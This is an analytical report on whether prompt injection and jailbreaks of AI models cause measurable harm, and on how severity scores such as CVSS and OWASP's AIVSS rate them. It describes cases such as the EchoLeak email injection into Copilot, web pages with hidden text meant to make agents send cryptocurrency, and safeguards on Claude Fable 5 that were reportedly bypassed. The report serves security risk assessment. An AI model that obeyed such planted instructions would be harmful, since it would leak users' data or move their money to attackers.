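Small losses can add up. If 100,000 people each lost €500 because a shopping agent followed a hidden instruction, the total would be €50 million, although no single case would make the news. Banks would probably notice the rise in disputed payments, but they might not connect it to the agent.

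The public can also know about a disaster without knowing that a model vulnerability contributed to it. The Cline compromise is public, for example, but an injection is only the probable cause. If a similar attack shut down a hospital, databases might record the incident as ordinary ransomware. Secrecy and poor logs could therefore hide a model's role in a catastrophe, but they could hardly hide deaths or a hospital closure.

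## Are attackers still learning to use model flaws, or do the flaws offer them little?

Secrecy is a better explanation for the lack of reported small losses than for the lack of reported disasters, so two other explanations for the low recorded harm remain. Attackers may still be learning how to profit from model flaws, in which case harm will rise as criminal tools spread and AI agents gain access to more money and data. Or the flaws may offer attackers little that they can't get more easily in other ways, in which case harm will stay low. The second explanation is well supported for jailbreaks, because criminals have substitutes. It may also be true of prompt injection now but no longer true in two years.

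### Attackers ignore most software flaws too

A low rate of abuse is normal for security flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 software flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. That is equal to 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The share fell because the number of published flaws grew by 45% in six months, while newly exploited ones grew by only 10%. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025, so the growth in published flaws did not bring more early attacks.

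Cumulative counts are higher. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) found in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* that attackers had tried to exploit 6.4% of all published flaws (12,243 of 192,035) between July 2016 and December 2022. But according to Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, for half of all exploited flaws, exploitation never turned up in more than 0.02% of organisations.

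Jacobs and colleagues were describing the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation of a given CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* defines exploitation as an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The evidence comes from sensors on company networks and from honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attackers. The system predicts attempts fairly well. In October 2023, attackers went after about 65% of the flaws that EPSS had given at least a 10% chance of exploitation, but only 4% of those that CVSS rated 7 or higher.

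The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear fix. A failed attack counts as exploitation, even one on a honeypot, but scanning and researchers' demonstrations do not. CISA's list is much shorter than Garrity's. It included only 12 of 61 flaws that Garrity's company, VulnCheck, had seen attackers use against its decoys.

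Applying the 1.4% to model flaws would be a mistake because nobody has agreed on what counts as one flaw. Counting every working jailbreak prompt separately gives millions of flaws, almost none of which attackers use. But if prompt injection is a single flaw, attackers have already exploited it, since searches of the web have found hostile attempts. Most jailbreaks never get a CVE number, and prompt injection has no clear fix of the kind CISA requires. The sensors behind EPSS mostly detect known patterns, so they could miss injections, which attackers can word in countless ways.

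Most published software flaws lead to no known crime, so AI is not unusual in having many demonstrated flaws and few known victims. The total harm could still be large, because one widely exploited flaw can do more damage than thousands that attackers ignore.

Attackers do target AI products, and 28 of Garrity's 495 flaws are in AI systems. Those who attacked Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, didn't need to manipulate a model. They used software flaws to get in, stole credentials that were probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency.

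### What an injection has to compete with

A thief who wants a firm's money or data can plant instructions for its AI agent, trick an employee into giving up a password, or buy a password that someone else has stolen. The expected profit from each method is roughly

*profit = targets × share the attack can work on × probability of success × payoff per success − cost*

A stolen password is cheap, and the thief learns at once whether it works. If it does, they can look around the account and decide what to take. Phishing takes more effort but can reach anyone with an inbox, and some operations now get past one-time login codes. *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one, run by human operators, that shows victims a fake login window and captures both the password and the code. The criminals used the names of AI products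 as bait and did not need to attack the models.

Injection is harder to plan because the attacker often doesn't know which model the victim uses, what tools it has or why an attempt failed, and a model update can break an injection that worked the day before. A successful injection may also produce only one action, within the agent's permissions, whereas a stolen password gives access to the whole account.

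The table compares the methods for an attacker with 10,000 targets. Most of the figures are invented, but the 0.5% is the lowest success rate in the injection competition described earlier, and the $150 is the monthly price of criminal injection tools that Tarre (2026) reports in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*.

| Method | Share of targets it can work on | Success rate | Payoff per success | Cost | Expected profit |
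|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords | 100% | 0.2% | $200 | $100 | $3,900 |
| Phishing | 100% | 0.3% | $200 | $300 | $5,700 |
| Injection, few useful agents | 5% | 0.5% | $200 | $150 | $350 |
| Injection, many useful agents | 40% | 0.5% | $400 | $150 | $7,850 |

A sensible criminal sticks to phishing while there are few useful agents to attack. Prompt injection becomes the best choice once more targets have agents with valuable access, even though it works no better than before. Crime that uses prompt injection could therefore increase even if the technique succeeds less often in tests.

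The older methods are improving too. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a criminal used a team of AI agents to compromise the credentials. If such tools let a thief try ten times as many passwords for the same money, the expected profit in the first row would rise to $39,900, and injection would again be a poor choice.

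These averages describe mass fraud. A targeted attacker may choose injection because it provides access they couldn't get by buying a password, as it probably did at Cline. Even if injection is never profitable for mass crime, a few targeted attacks could be very costly.

### Substitutes for a jailbreak

A criminal who wants a model's help with an attack can use an open-weight model, whose developer has published its files, instead of jailbreaking a well-protected one. They can run it on their own machines, where no provider can see what they do with it, and can often remove its safety training.

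On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC linked attackers' lower costs to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Such resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models. The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness. It said the tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but gave typical attackers no new capability. The attacks were easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

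An open model can let an attacker avoid both a provider's refusals and its monitoring. A reseller mainly hides the customer's identity, and the underlying model may still refuse a request unless the reseller also supplies a jailbreak. The NCSC's statement is therefore stronger evidence that criminals can avoid account bans than that they no longer need jailbreaks.

Open models still have drawbacks. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The model was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In July 2026, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel said that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models required more expertise and computing power. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), which quotes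 Walton, also describes underground markets that sell jailbroken versions of leading models. Few people would pay for jailbroken versions if free models were just as good for every purpose.

Weaker commercial models can be substitutes too. In June 2026, the US government restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon reportedly bypassed its safeguards. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models could reproduce the same demonstrations. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but if it is correct, the jailbreak offered attackers almost nothing new.

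Substitutes such as open models reduce the harm that a jailbreak adds, but not the total harm from AI. If open models keep improving, crimes committed with AI could multiply even as jailbreaks matter less. Jailbreaks would still matter for a protected model with a large lead in some dangerous field.

### Signs that criminals are learning

The best evidence that criminals are preparing to use prompt injection comes from Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*. The security company watched closed criminal forums and found people developing, refining and selling tools that use indirect injection. It expects injections in calendar invitations and malicious advertising in the coming months. Researchers had already shown that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini Enterprise leak data, so the calendar attacks would use a known technique.

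Proofpoint's findings appeared in July 2026. An August article by Underhill (2026), *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, draws on the same research, so it isn't independent evidence of a new wave. An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but not that the tool works or that anyone has made money with it, since criminals also defraud each other.

Some attempted attacks now have an obvious route to profit. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. Such payments are hard to reverse, so even a low success rate could be profitable if enough agents controlled wallets. By October, criminals were also putting instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails. These findings don't establish that anyone lost money,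 but they differ from those of earlier web searches, which turned up mostly pranks.

Criminals' use of AI for other purposes suggests that many are still inexperienced. Sophos, another security company, found that only a limited number had added generative AI to their toolkits, though it had seen more offers to hire AI specialists since January 2026. In the JadePuffer attack, a lone hacker used AI agents to automate most of an extortion scheme. Walton told Axios that the AI may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, which would have prevented the hacker from collecting it. Walton also said the attack didn't encrypt the victim's data in a recoverable way, so the hacker couldn't have restored it.

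The targets are also becoming more valuable. Garrity notes that companies increasingly give AI products access to sensitive information and important infrastructure. A prompt injection that could only spoil a summary in 2023 might make an AI product send a payment in 2027, so criminals can benefit without better techniques.

### How long did SQL injection take?

SQL injection gives some idea of how long mass abuse of a flaw can take to develop. The hacker magazine *Phrack* published an early description in December 1998. More than six years later, in 2005, the American payment processor CardSystems disclosed a breach that had exposed about 40 million card accounts, and investigators traced it to SQL injection. By 2008, nearly ten years after the *Phrack* article, criminals were using automated tools to plant malicious code in hundreds of thousands of web pages.

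Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, a little over four years ago. SQL injection was the same age in early 2003 and had not yet caused its best-known disasters, so dismissing it then would have been a serious mistake. Those disasters probably came later largely because companies put more valuable databases behind their sites as the web grew. Companies are now similarly connecting agents to valuable systems.

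But SQL injection is an easy example to pick because it turned out badly. "Juice jacking", the theft of data through public phone chargers, was publicly demonstrated in 2011. Twelve years later, the US communications regulator still knew of no confirmed case. Thieves had simpler ways to steal data, and phone makers added prompts that made the attack harder. Prompt injection could follow either course.

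Modern attackers are fast, which makes four quiet years look more reassuring. Among the flaws in Garrity's count, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, and attackers had exploited nearly a quarter by the day of publication. But those figures leave out flaws that attackers haven't used yet, and they mostly concern new examples of familiar kinds of flaw, which take less time to learn to exploit than new kinds.

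### The case for low risk

Risk can be low even when models are insecure, as long as attacks usually fail before they cause large losses and attackers have better options.

The defences are improving, and several can act on the same attack, so none has to be perfect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes protections in the model, the filters around it, the software that runs the agent and the agent's tools. Suppose a model ignores 99% of injections, a filter catches 80% of the rest, limits on permissions block half of what remains, and users reject half of the remaining actions. Only one attempt in 2,000 then succeeds.

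Human approval is most useful for the actions that could do the most damage. People may approve the fiftieth request to open a file without reading it, but they are more likely to notice a request to send $20,000 to an unknown account. Firms can also cap payments and require a second person to approve large ones, as many already do for payments their employees make. An attacker then has to settle for small sums or find a firm that lacks these controls.

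A provider can also improve a hosted model for every customer at once, so an attacker who builds a business around one jailbreak or injection may suddenly lose it. After the Amazon researchers' report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases, a result that a US government testing centre verified, according to Resilient Cyber. With ordinary software, users have to install each fix, and Jacobs and colleagues cite research finding that the typical company fixed only 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. An old flaw on a neglected web server can stay useful to attackers for years.

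If agents with payment access begin to lose money, firms can withdraw that access, insurers can demand limits and developers can require confirmation more often. Forecasts that multiply today's attack success rates by the number of agents expected in 2028 leave out these reactions.

Criminals have been able to learn attacks from published research for years. Many people use AI assistants to read email and browse the web, and plenty of attackers would like to steal from them. If prompt injection made this easy, many attackers would probably have tried it at scale by now, and banks or AI providers should have noticed some of the losses.

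These arguments are strong for the assistants most people have used so far, but weaker for agents that act without supervision. The defences in the calculation above are not independent, since an injection disguised as a routine step may get past the model, the filter and the user. People also want agents so they don't have to approve every step, and a long run without trouble will tempt them to review fewer. The 99% figure for Anthropic's classifier covers only one known technique, and attackers can look for others.

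A period with few attacks is also weak evidence about systems whose powers are changing. Suppose that, on average over four years, only 2% of AI assistants could make payments without approval. Those four years would provide about as much experience of unsupervised payments as one month in which every assistant could make them, which is too little to judge a new payment system safe.

The outlook for AI-assisted attacks changed quickly in late 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November, when the NCSC's chief executive predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements are about different things, and neither is about attacks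 on models, but they are a reason not to rely on last quarter's record.

Someone could give that reply every year to explain away another year without serious harm, so people who expect harm to rise should say what they expect to see and by when.

### Observations that would favour each explanation

The table lists signs to look for over the next two years. They are more useful than a rising total, which, as with the incident databases, would not show whether attackers are still learning or the flaws offer them little.

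| What to watch | Attackers are still learning | The flaws offer little |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal injection tools | Sellers keep their customers, and investigators trace losses to the tools | Adverts continue without victims, or sellers give up |
| Losses per 1,000 agents that can make payments | Rise as attackers gain experience | Stay low or fall as more firms adopt such agents |
| Firms where agents handle most email | Criminals switch from phishing staff to injecting agents | Criminals keep targeting staff and passwords |
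| Price of jailbroken access to leading models | Stays well above the cost of running an open model | Falls towards that cost |
| Serious crimes committed with AI | Investigators find that a jailbreak provided help unavailable elsewhere | Attackers mostly used open models or harmless-looking requests |

The second row would be the most informative, but it requires figures for both losses and agents' permissions, which companies rarely publish. Prices on criminal forums are easier to observe. If injection tools still cost $150 a month at the end of 2027 and no investigator has traced a substantial loss to one, it will be much harder to argue that criminals only need more time. A few well-documented thefts from agents with ordinary safeguards would be strong evidence against the view that injection offers criminals little.

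## Can the scores used for software flaws rate prompt injection?

Security teams must prioritise flaws before they know whether criminals profit from prompt injection. For ordinary software, they often start with the CVSS score. CVSS can also describe an injection flaw in a particular product, but the score depends heavily on judgements that its definitions leave open. Microsoft gave one flaw in its office assistant 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5. Two more defensible judgements would lower the score to 5.3.

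### How the CVSS formula works

In CVSS version 3.1, an assessor picks a value for each of eight metrics, and each value stands for a fixed number. The table lists the metrics, using definitions from FIRST, the nonprofit that owns CVSS.

| Metric | What the assessor judges | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85; adjacent 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.2 |
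| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 if scope changes) |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone else has to take part | None 0.85; required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or changed (selects the formula) |
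| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much secrecy, accuracy or service the victim loses | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |

The first four metrics give the exploitability:

*exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI*

The three kinds of loss combine into an impact sub-score (ISS):

*ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)*

If the scope is unchanged, the rest is simple:

*impact = 6.42 × ISS*

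*score = impact + exploitability*

If the scope changes, the formula gives a higher result:

*impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15*

*score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability)*

The assessor caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores zero. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or above count as critical. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the same formulas.

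CVSS adds a score for ease of attack to a score for damage, whereas expected harm is the probability of success multiplied by the loss. A flaw that is easy to exploit but almost harmless can therefore still score as "medium" in CVSS. For example, if an assessor rates a translation app's writing a poem about cheese as a low loss of integrity that anyone on the internet can cause, the impact is only 1.4, but exploitability adds 3.9, for a total of 5.3.

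The result is a base score, which is meant to be the same for every user. Optional temporal metrics adjust it for how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw and whether a fix exists, and environmental metrics adjust it for one organisation's circumstances. Usually only the base score is public. FIRST places the number of customers and the money lost outside CVSS.

### EchoLeak: 9.3 or 7.5?

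EchoLeak is an injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's email to answer questions. The security team Aim Labs found it, and Microsoft published it in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. An attacker sends an email containing instructions for the assistant. According to a social media post quoted on Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* page, the email can stay unread until the user asks Copilot a routine question and Copilot retrieves it as background. The instructions could then make Copilot disclose information to the attacker.

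Both scores appear in the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability catalogue. Microsoft and the NVD agreed on six of the eight metrics. They both thought that an attacker could work over the internet, with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction, and that the loss would be high for confidentiality and zero for availability. The exploitability is therefore the same in both cases:

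*8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89*

The NVD recorded no loss of integrity and no change of scope. This gives an ISS of 0.56 and an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, and the total of 7.48 rounds up to 7.5. Microsoft recorded a low loss of integrity and a changed scope, which raises the ISS to 0.657 and the impact to 4.72. The total is then 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89), which rounds up to 9.3.

Changing one judgement at a time gives the contribution of each.

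| Scope | Loss of integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 (NVD) |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 |
| Changed | None | 8.6 |
| Changed | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Scope accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points and integrity for the other 0.7. The NVD's integrity rating fits the published description better, because the description mentions only disclosure. Microsoft may have counted the hijacked answer as altered data, but the record doesn't include a reason.

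Scope is harder to settle. It changes if a flaw in one component lets an attacker reach resources that a different authority protects. The scope is unchanged if Microsoft 365's access controls cover both Copilot and the mailbox, but it changes if Copilot is a separate component with access to the mailbox. AI assistants are useful because they can access other systems, so this question will come up with nearly every agent.

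A third assessor, CISA, also found the flaw hard to rate. It labels the technical impact of published flaws as "partial" or "total". Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a log of changes to the record, shows that CISA chose "partial" on 11 June and had changed it to "total" three days later.

Assessors agree more often on other flaws in AI software. NIST, which runs the NVD, compared its CVSS metric values with those chosen by HiddenLayer, an AI security company that publishes CVEs. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) reports that 92.6% of the values matched, whereas EchoLeak's assessors agreed on six of eight (75%). One example is too few to show that injection flaws are harder to score in general, but an assistant's wide access would be expected to complicate scoring on the two disputed metrics.

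### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) removed the scope metric. Assessors now rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the flawed system and once for any other affected systems. For EchoLeak, they would have to state which system lost confidentiality, so a reader could see where two assessors disagreed. Assessors would still have to decide where to draw the boundary between Copilot and the mailbox.

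Version 4.0 also split attack complexity in two and gave user interaction a third value. It replaced the old formula with a table of scores and a method for scoring flaws that fall between the table's entries.

In the new version, if an assessor leaves the exploit maturity blank, the flaw also gets the same score as if someone had already attacked it. This default is cautious for ordinary software, but demonstrations of injection flaws far outnumber known attacks, so a flaw can get the worst-case score when no attack is known. An organisation can lower the score by entering what it knows, but these attacks leave so few traces that it can't easily rule them out.

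EchoLeak's record has no 4.0 score, although Microsoft published the flaw 19 months after the new version came out.

### Attacks that work some of the time

In version 3.1, attack complexity is low if an attacker can expect repeatable success, and high if success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control. An injection that works on 8.5% of tries, the rate for the most vulnerable model in the competition described earlier, fits neither description well. Any single try will probably fail, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries can expect about 85 successes. If Microsoft had chosen "high" for EchoLeak, the score would have been 7.5 instead of 9.3.

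Neither choice reflects how likely an injection is to work. Choosing "high" lowers the exploitability score by 43%, which is the most this metric can lower it. If everything else is equal, an injection that works 95% of the time causes 190 times as much expected harm as one that works 0.5% of the time.

Version 4.0 makes it clearer which metric covers repeated attempts, but it doesn't score them more precisely. FIRST now limits attack complexity to the steps needed to get around security measures and excludes the number of attempts. A separate metric, attack requirements, covers attacks that may need several launches because they depend on conditions such as timing. A model's random choice of words seems to fit this second metric. If the injection also has to get past a filter, attack complexity is high as well. But the scoring table combines the two metrics into only two levels. A flaw drops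 to the lower level if it has attack requirements, high complexity or both, and only a small adjustment separates flaws within a level.

### Users who only ask for a summary

In version 3.1, user interaction is either "none" or "required". FIRST defines it as required if someone other than the attacker, or a process that person starts, has to take part. By that wording, a user who asks Copilot a question takes part in the EchoLeak attack. Microsoft and the NVD both chose "none", perhaps because the user never opens the email or decides anything about it. Choosing "required" would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2.

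If an assessor accepted the NVD's view of the impact but chose high complexity and required interaction, EchoLeak would score 5.3, the same as the poem about cheese. With Microsoft's view of the impact, those two choices would give 6.9. The same flaw can therefore score from 5.3 to 9.3 without anyone misreading the definitions.

The third value for user interaction in version 4.0 is an improvement. "Passive" interaction is limited and involuntary, such as visiting a website that an attacker has altered, and asking for a summary fits that well. "Active" interaction includes accepting a security warning, so it would suit an agent that needs the user's approval before it sends anything. An agent that reads every new email on its own needs no user interaction. The same injected text could get any of the three values, depending on how the owner has set up the agent.

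### Impact and permissions

A base score assumes the reasonable worst case across everywhere a product is used. If a flaw needs a particular configuration, assessors have to assume that configuration. This works tolerably for a web server, which does much the same job everywhere, but less well for an AI agent, because two companies can give the same agent very different powers.

Suppose a prompt injection works over the internet without privileges or user interaction, and the scope is unchanged. It scores 5.3 if the agent can only write text and the worst result is a misleading answer, but 9.8 if the agent can read, change and delete everything in the system.

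Environmental metrics exist for this problem. A firm whose assistant can see only documents of little value could change EchoLeak's confidentiality loss from high to low, which would reduce Microsoft's 9.3 to 7.2. But the firm has to know what each of its agents can reach, and that changes whenever someone connects another account. Even a carefully adjusted score doesn't measure money, so an agent that can pay invoices of up to €500 and one that can pay up to €500,000 may both get "high" for integrity.

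### An experiment with 56 attacks

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested whether existing scoring systems can tell attacks on language models apart. They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types: jailbreaks that need access to the model's internals, jailbreaks that don't, prompt injection, evasion, poisoning, copying a model, and finding out what data it was trained on. They scored each attack with CVSS and three other systems: DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating, which give numbers, and SSVC, which sorts flaws into categories for a decision tree.

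They calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for the numerical systems, and entropy for CVSS and SSVC. Entropy is zero if every attack gets the same value and rises as the values become more varied. They found minimal variation across the attacks and concluded that many of the factors are inadequate for attacks on language models, especially factors with a fixed set of values, like CVSS's. Systems with more general factors separated the attacks better.

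The conclusion may be right, but using AI models as raters weakens the evidence for it. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity scored the attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged and rounded the scores, then reviewed the reasoning themselves. Averaging can remove variation in the original ratings. If three raters give one attack 2, 5 and 8, and another 8, 5 and 2, both attacks average 5. The models may also give similar ratings to any attack described in similar academic language. The study therefore can't separate the limits of the scales from the effects of how the models rate.

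A check against nine known software flaws offers only limited reassurance about the models' scoring. The models' choices matched all the published CVSS values for seven of the flaws. They matched all the SSVC values for only one, although about three quarters of the individual SSVC values agreed. The flaws date from 2014 to 2019, so the models may have been trained on the published scores, which was not possible for the new attacks.

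The study also rated methods of attack, while CVSS rates flaws in products. Without a product, nobody can say what permissions an attacker would gain, so the impact metrics do little to distinguish one attack from another. The low variation in scores might be correct if the 56 attacks were about equally severe. Checking that would require a record of the harm each attack had caused, and no such record exists.

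### Which flaws get a CVE?

A CVE entry has to name an affected product, so an injection flaw is most likely to get one when it belongs to a specific product and an organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers decides to publish it. Microsoft itself issued the number for EchoLeak. The compromised Amazon Q extension also got a CVE, and its users could check whether they had the altered version.

The general weakness behind prompt injection fits poorly in the catalogue of software flaws because it isn't a bug in one product. The same is true of a jailbreak that works on models from several developers, which is one reason jailbreaks need their own severity scales.

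EchoLeak's entry shows how a CVE serves a different purpose when the product is an online service. The entry lists no version number, and the product is tagged as exclusively hosted. Customers had nothing to install because Microsoft could fix the flaw on its own servers. A CVSS score normally helps people decide what to patch first, but EchoLeak's 9.3 is mainly a historical record, and it remains in the entry even though the fix has removed most of the risk.

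Flaws with identical scores may pose very different threats, as a second Copilot flaw shows. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), Microsoft gave it the same metric values as EchoLeak, and so the same score of 9.3, but rated exploitation "less likely". The temporal metrics lower the score to 8.1, because Microsoft had issued a fix and considered the exploit unproven. EPSS, which estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, gave this one 0.5%. In November 2026 it gave EchoLeak 7.2%, about 14 times as much. The two estimates may come from different dates, and such predictions have little practical use once the vendor has fixed the flaw.

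CVE entries are also hard to count by type. Microsoft titled EchoLeak an "information disclosure vulnerability", so a search of titles for "prompt injection" would miss it. A search by category would mix it with other flaws, because its category covers many kinds of injection in ordinary software. The count of prompt injection entries therefore depends on what vendors choose to publish and how they label it, and is a poor guide to how many such flaws exist.

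### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, has extended CVSS to AI agents with the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and raises it according to ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

The table gives OWASP's condition for a full point, followed by two illustrative ratings of Copilot in the EchoLeak case, one lenient and one strict.

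| Factor | Condition for a full point | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools, such as control of databases | 0 | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary-language prompts directly drive its plans and tools | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5 | 1 |
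| Non-determinism | Varies widely in what it does, with weak guardrails | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory between sessions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or cross between customers | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Works in complex arrangements with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or control flow, or run code it has written | 0 | 0 |
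| Total | | 3 | 7 |

The formula is

*AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F ÷ 10 × T) × M*

*B* is the CVSS 4.0 base score and *F* is the total of the ten factors. *T* is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if neither is known. *M* is 1 for weak or no mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

OWASP forbids the use of CVSS 3.1 scores as a starting point, so any AIVSS score for EchoLeak needs an assumed base. Suppose two assessors using version 4.0 arrived at 7.5 and 9.3 again. With a demonstration and no mitigations, the lower base gives

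*7.5 + 2.5 × 0.3 × 0.97 = 8.2*

on the lenient ratings, and 9.2 on the strict ones. The higher base gives 9.5 or 9.8. Most of the original disagreement remains on the lenient ratings, and the choice between lenient and strict moves the lower score across the line between high and critical.

AIVSS requires assessors to record an agent's powers, which a CVSS base score can leave out. If the agent-related factors add much more to the score than the original flaw does, OWASP advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of relying on a patch. This advice is sensible for prompt injection, which developers can't fully remove.

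AIVSS has serious problems as a measure of severity, because it pushes nearly every score towards the top of the scale. OWASP works through ten invented scenarios with CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated critical and the other three high. The scenario with a CVSS score of 2.1 is a prompt injection that gradually makes an online assistant less accurate, where the assistant has no access to tools. Its AIVSS score is 7.1, and the formula would still have produced 6.3 if its CVSS score had been zero.

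The score can also count the same danger twice. In one scenario, an agent's links to internal development tools raise the CVSS score because the damage can spread. The same links then add full points for tool use and for interaction with other agents.

OWASP sets the multiplier for a demonstration almost as high as the one for real attacks. It argues that injections are written in ordinary language and that AI can quickly turn a demonstration into an attack. That may be true of what attackers could do, but practitioners are trying to judge how much a demonstration differs from a real attack, and nearly equal multipliers assume that the difference is small.

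Mitigations lower the score too little. OWASP lets even strong ones cut it by only a third, reasoning that no control can remove all the risk. If a control stops 99% of attempts and attackers don't adapt, expected harm falls by 99%, but EchoLeak would still score between 5.5 and 6.5.

### Harm data or expert judgement?

None of these systems derives its weights from records of harm. For CVSS 3.1, a committee of specialists assigned metric values and severity levels to real vulnerabilities. The consultancy Deloitte then helped adjust the formula until its results matched the committee's ratings to within half a point. For version 4.0, FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of metric values into 270 groups and had experts compare examples from them.

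The CVSS formula reproduces the experts' views well. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* compared version 3 scores with scoring systems that agree completely with the experts' recorded opinions, and found an average difference of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.40. This agreement doesn't show that a flaw scoring 9 causes more damage than one scoring 7. It is even weaker evidence about prompt injection flaws if the experts were thinking of conventional software.

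AIVSS rests on less evidence. It weights its ten factors equally, so long-term memory adds as much to the score as the power to act without approval, and the document contains no data to support this. OWASP describes the 0.67 for strong mitigations as a provisional value that its designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report results. OWASP also warns users not to average scores or treat the difference between 9.4 and 9.7 as meaningful. But the method adds ten rough ratings together as if each half point meant the same amount of danger.

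In December 2025, OWASP surveyed its contributors about the relative severity of ten types of risk. They ranked access control violations first and manipulation of an agent's goals among the top three. In the worked AIVSS scenarios, however, goal manipulation has the lowest score, while cascading failures, which contributors ranked near the bottom, score 9.4. The comparison is loose because each score is for one invented scenario, not the whole type of risk.

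The average ratings in the survey covered only 31% of the available range. OWASP takes this narrow spread as support for treating the risks as closely connected, but it could equally mean that the experts had little basis for telling the risks apart.

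## How can the severity of a jailbreak be rated?

The severity of a jailbreak depends mainly on its capability gain, meaning what it lets an attacker do that they couldn't already do with other tools. Capability gain is hard to measure, so informed people can disagree about whether a given jailbreak matters at all. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models on the market, went offline for more than two weeks because of such a disagreement. Its developer, Anthropic, then drafted a severity scale with other companies. The scale rightly starts with capability gain, but one small judgement can decide whether a jailbreak is rated at the bottom of the scale or much higher.

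### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive work. Anyone could use Fable 5, so only its safeguards stopped the public from using those abilities.

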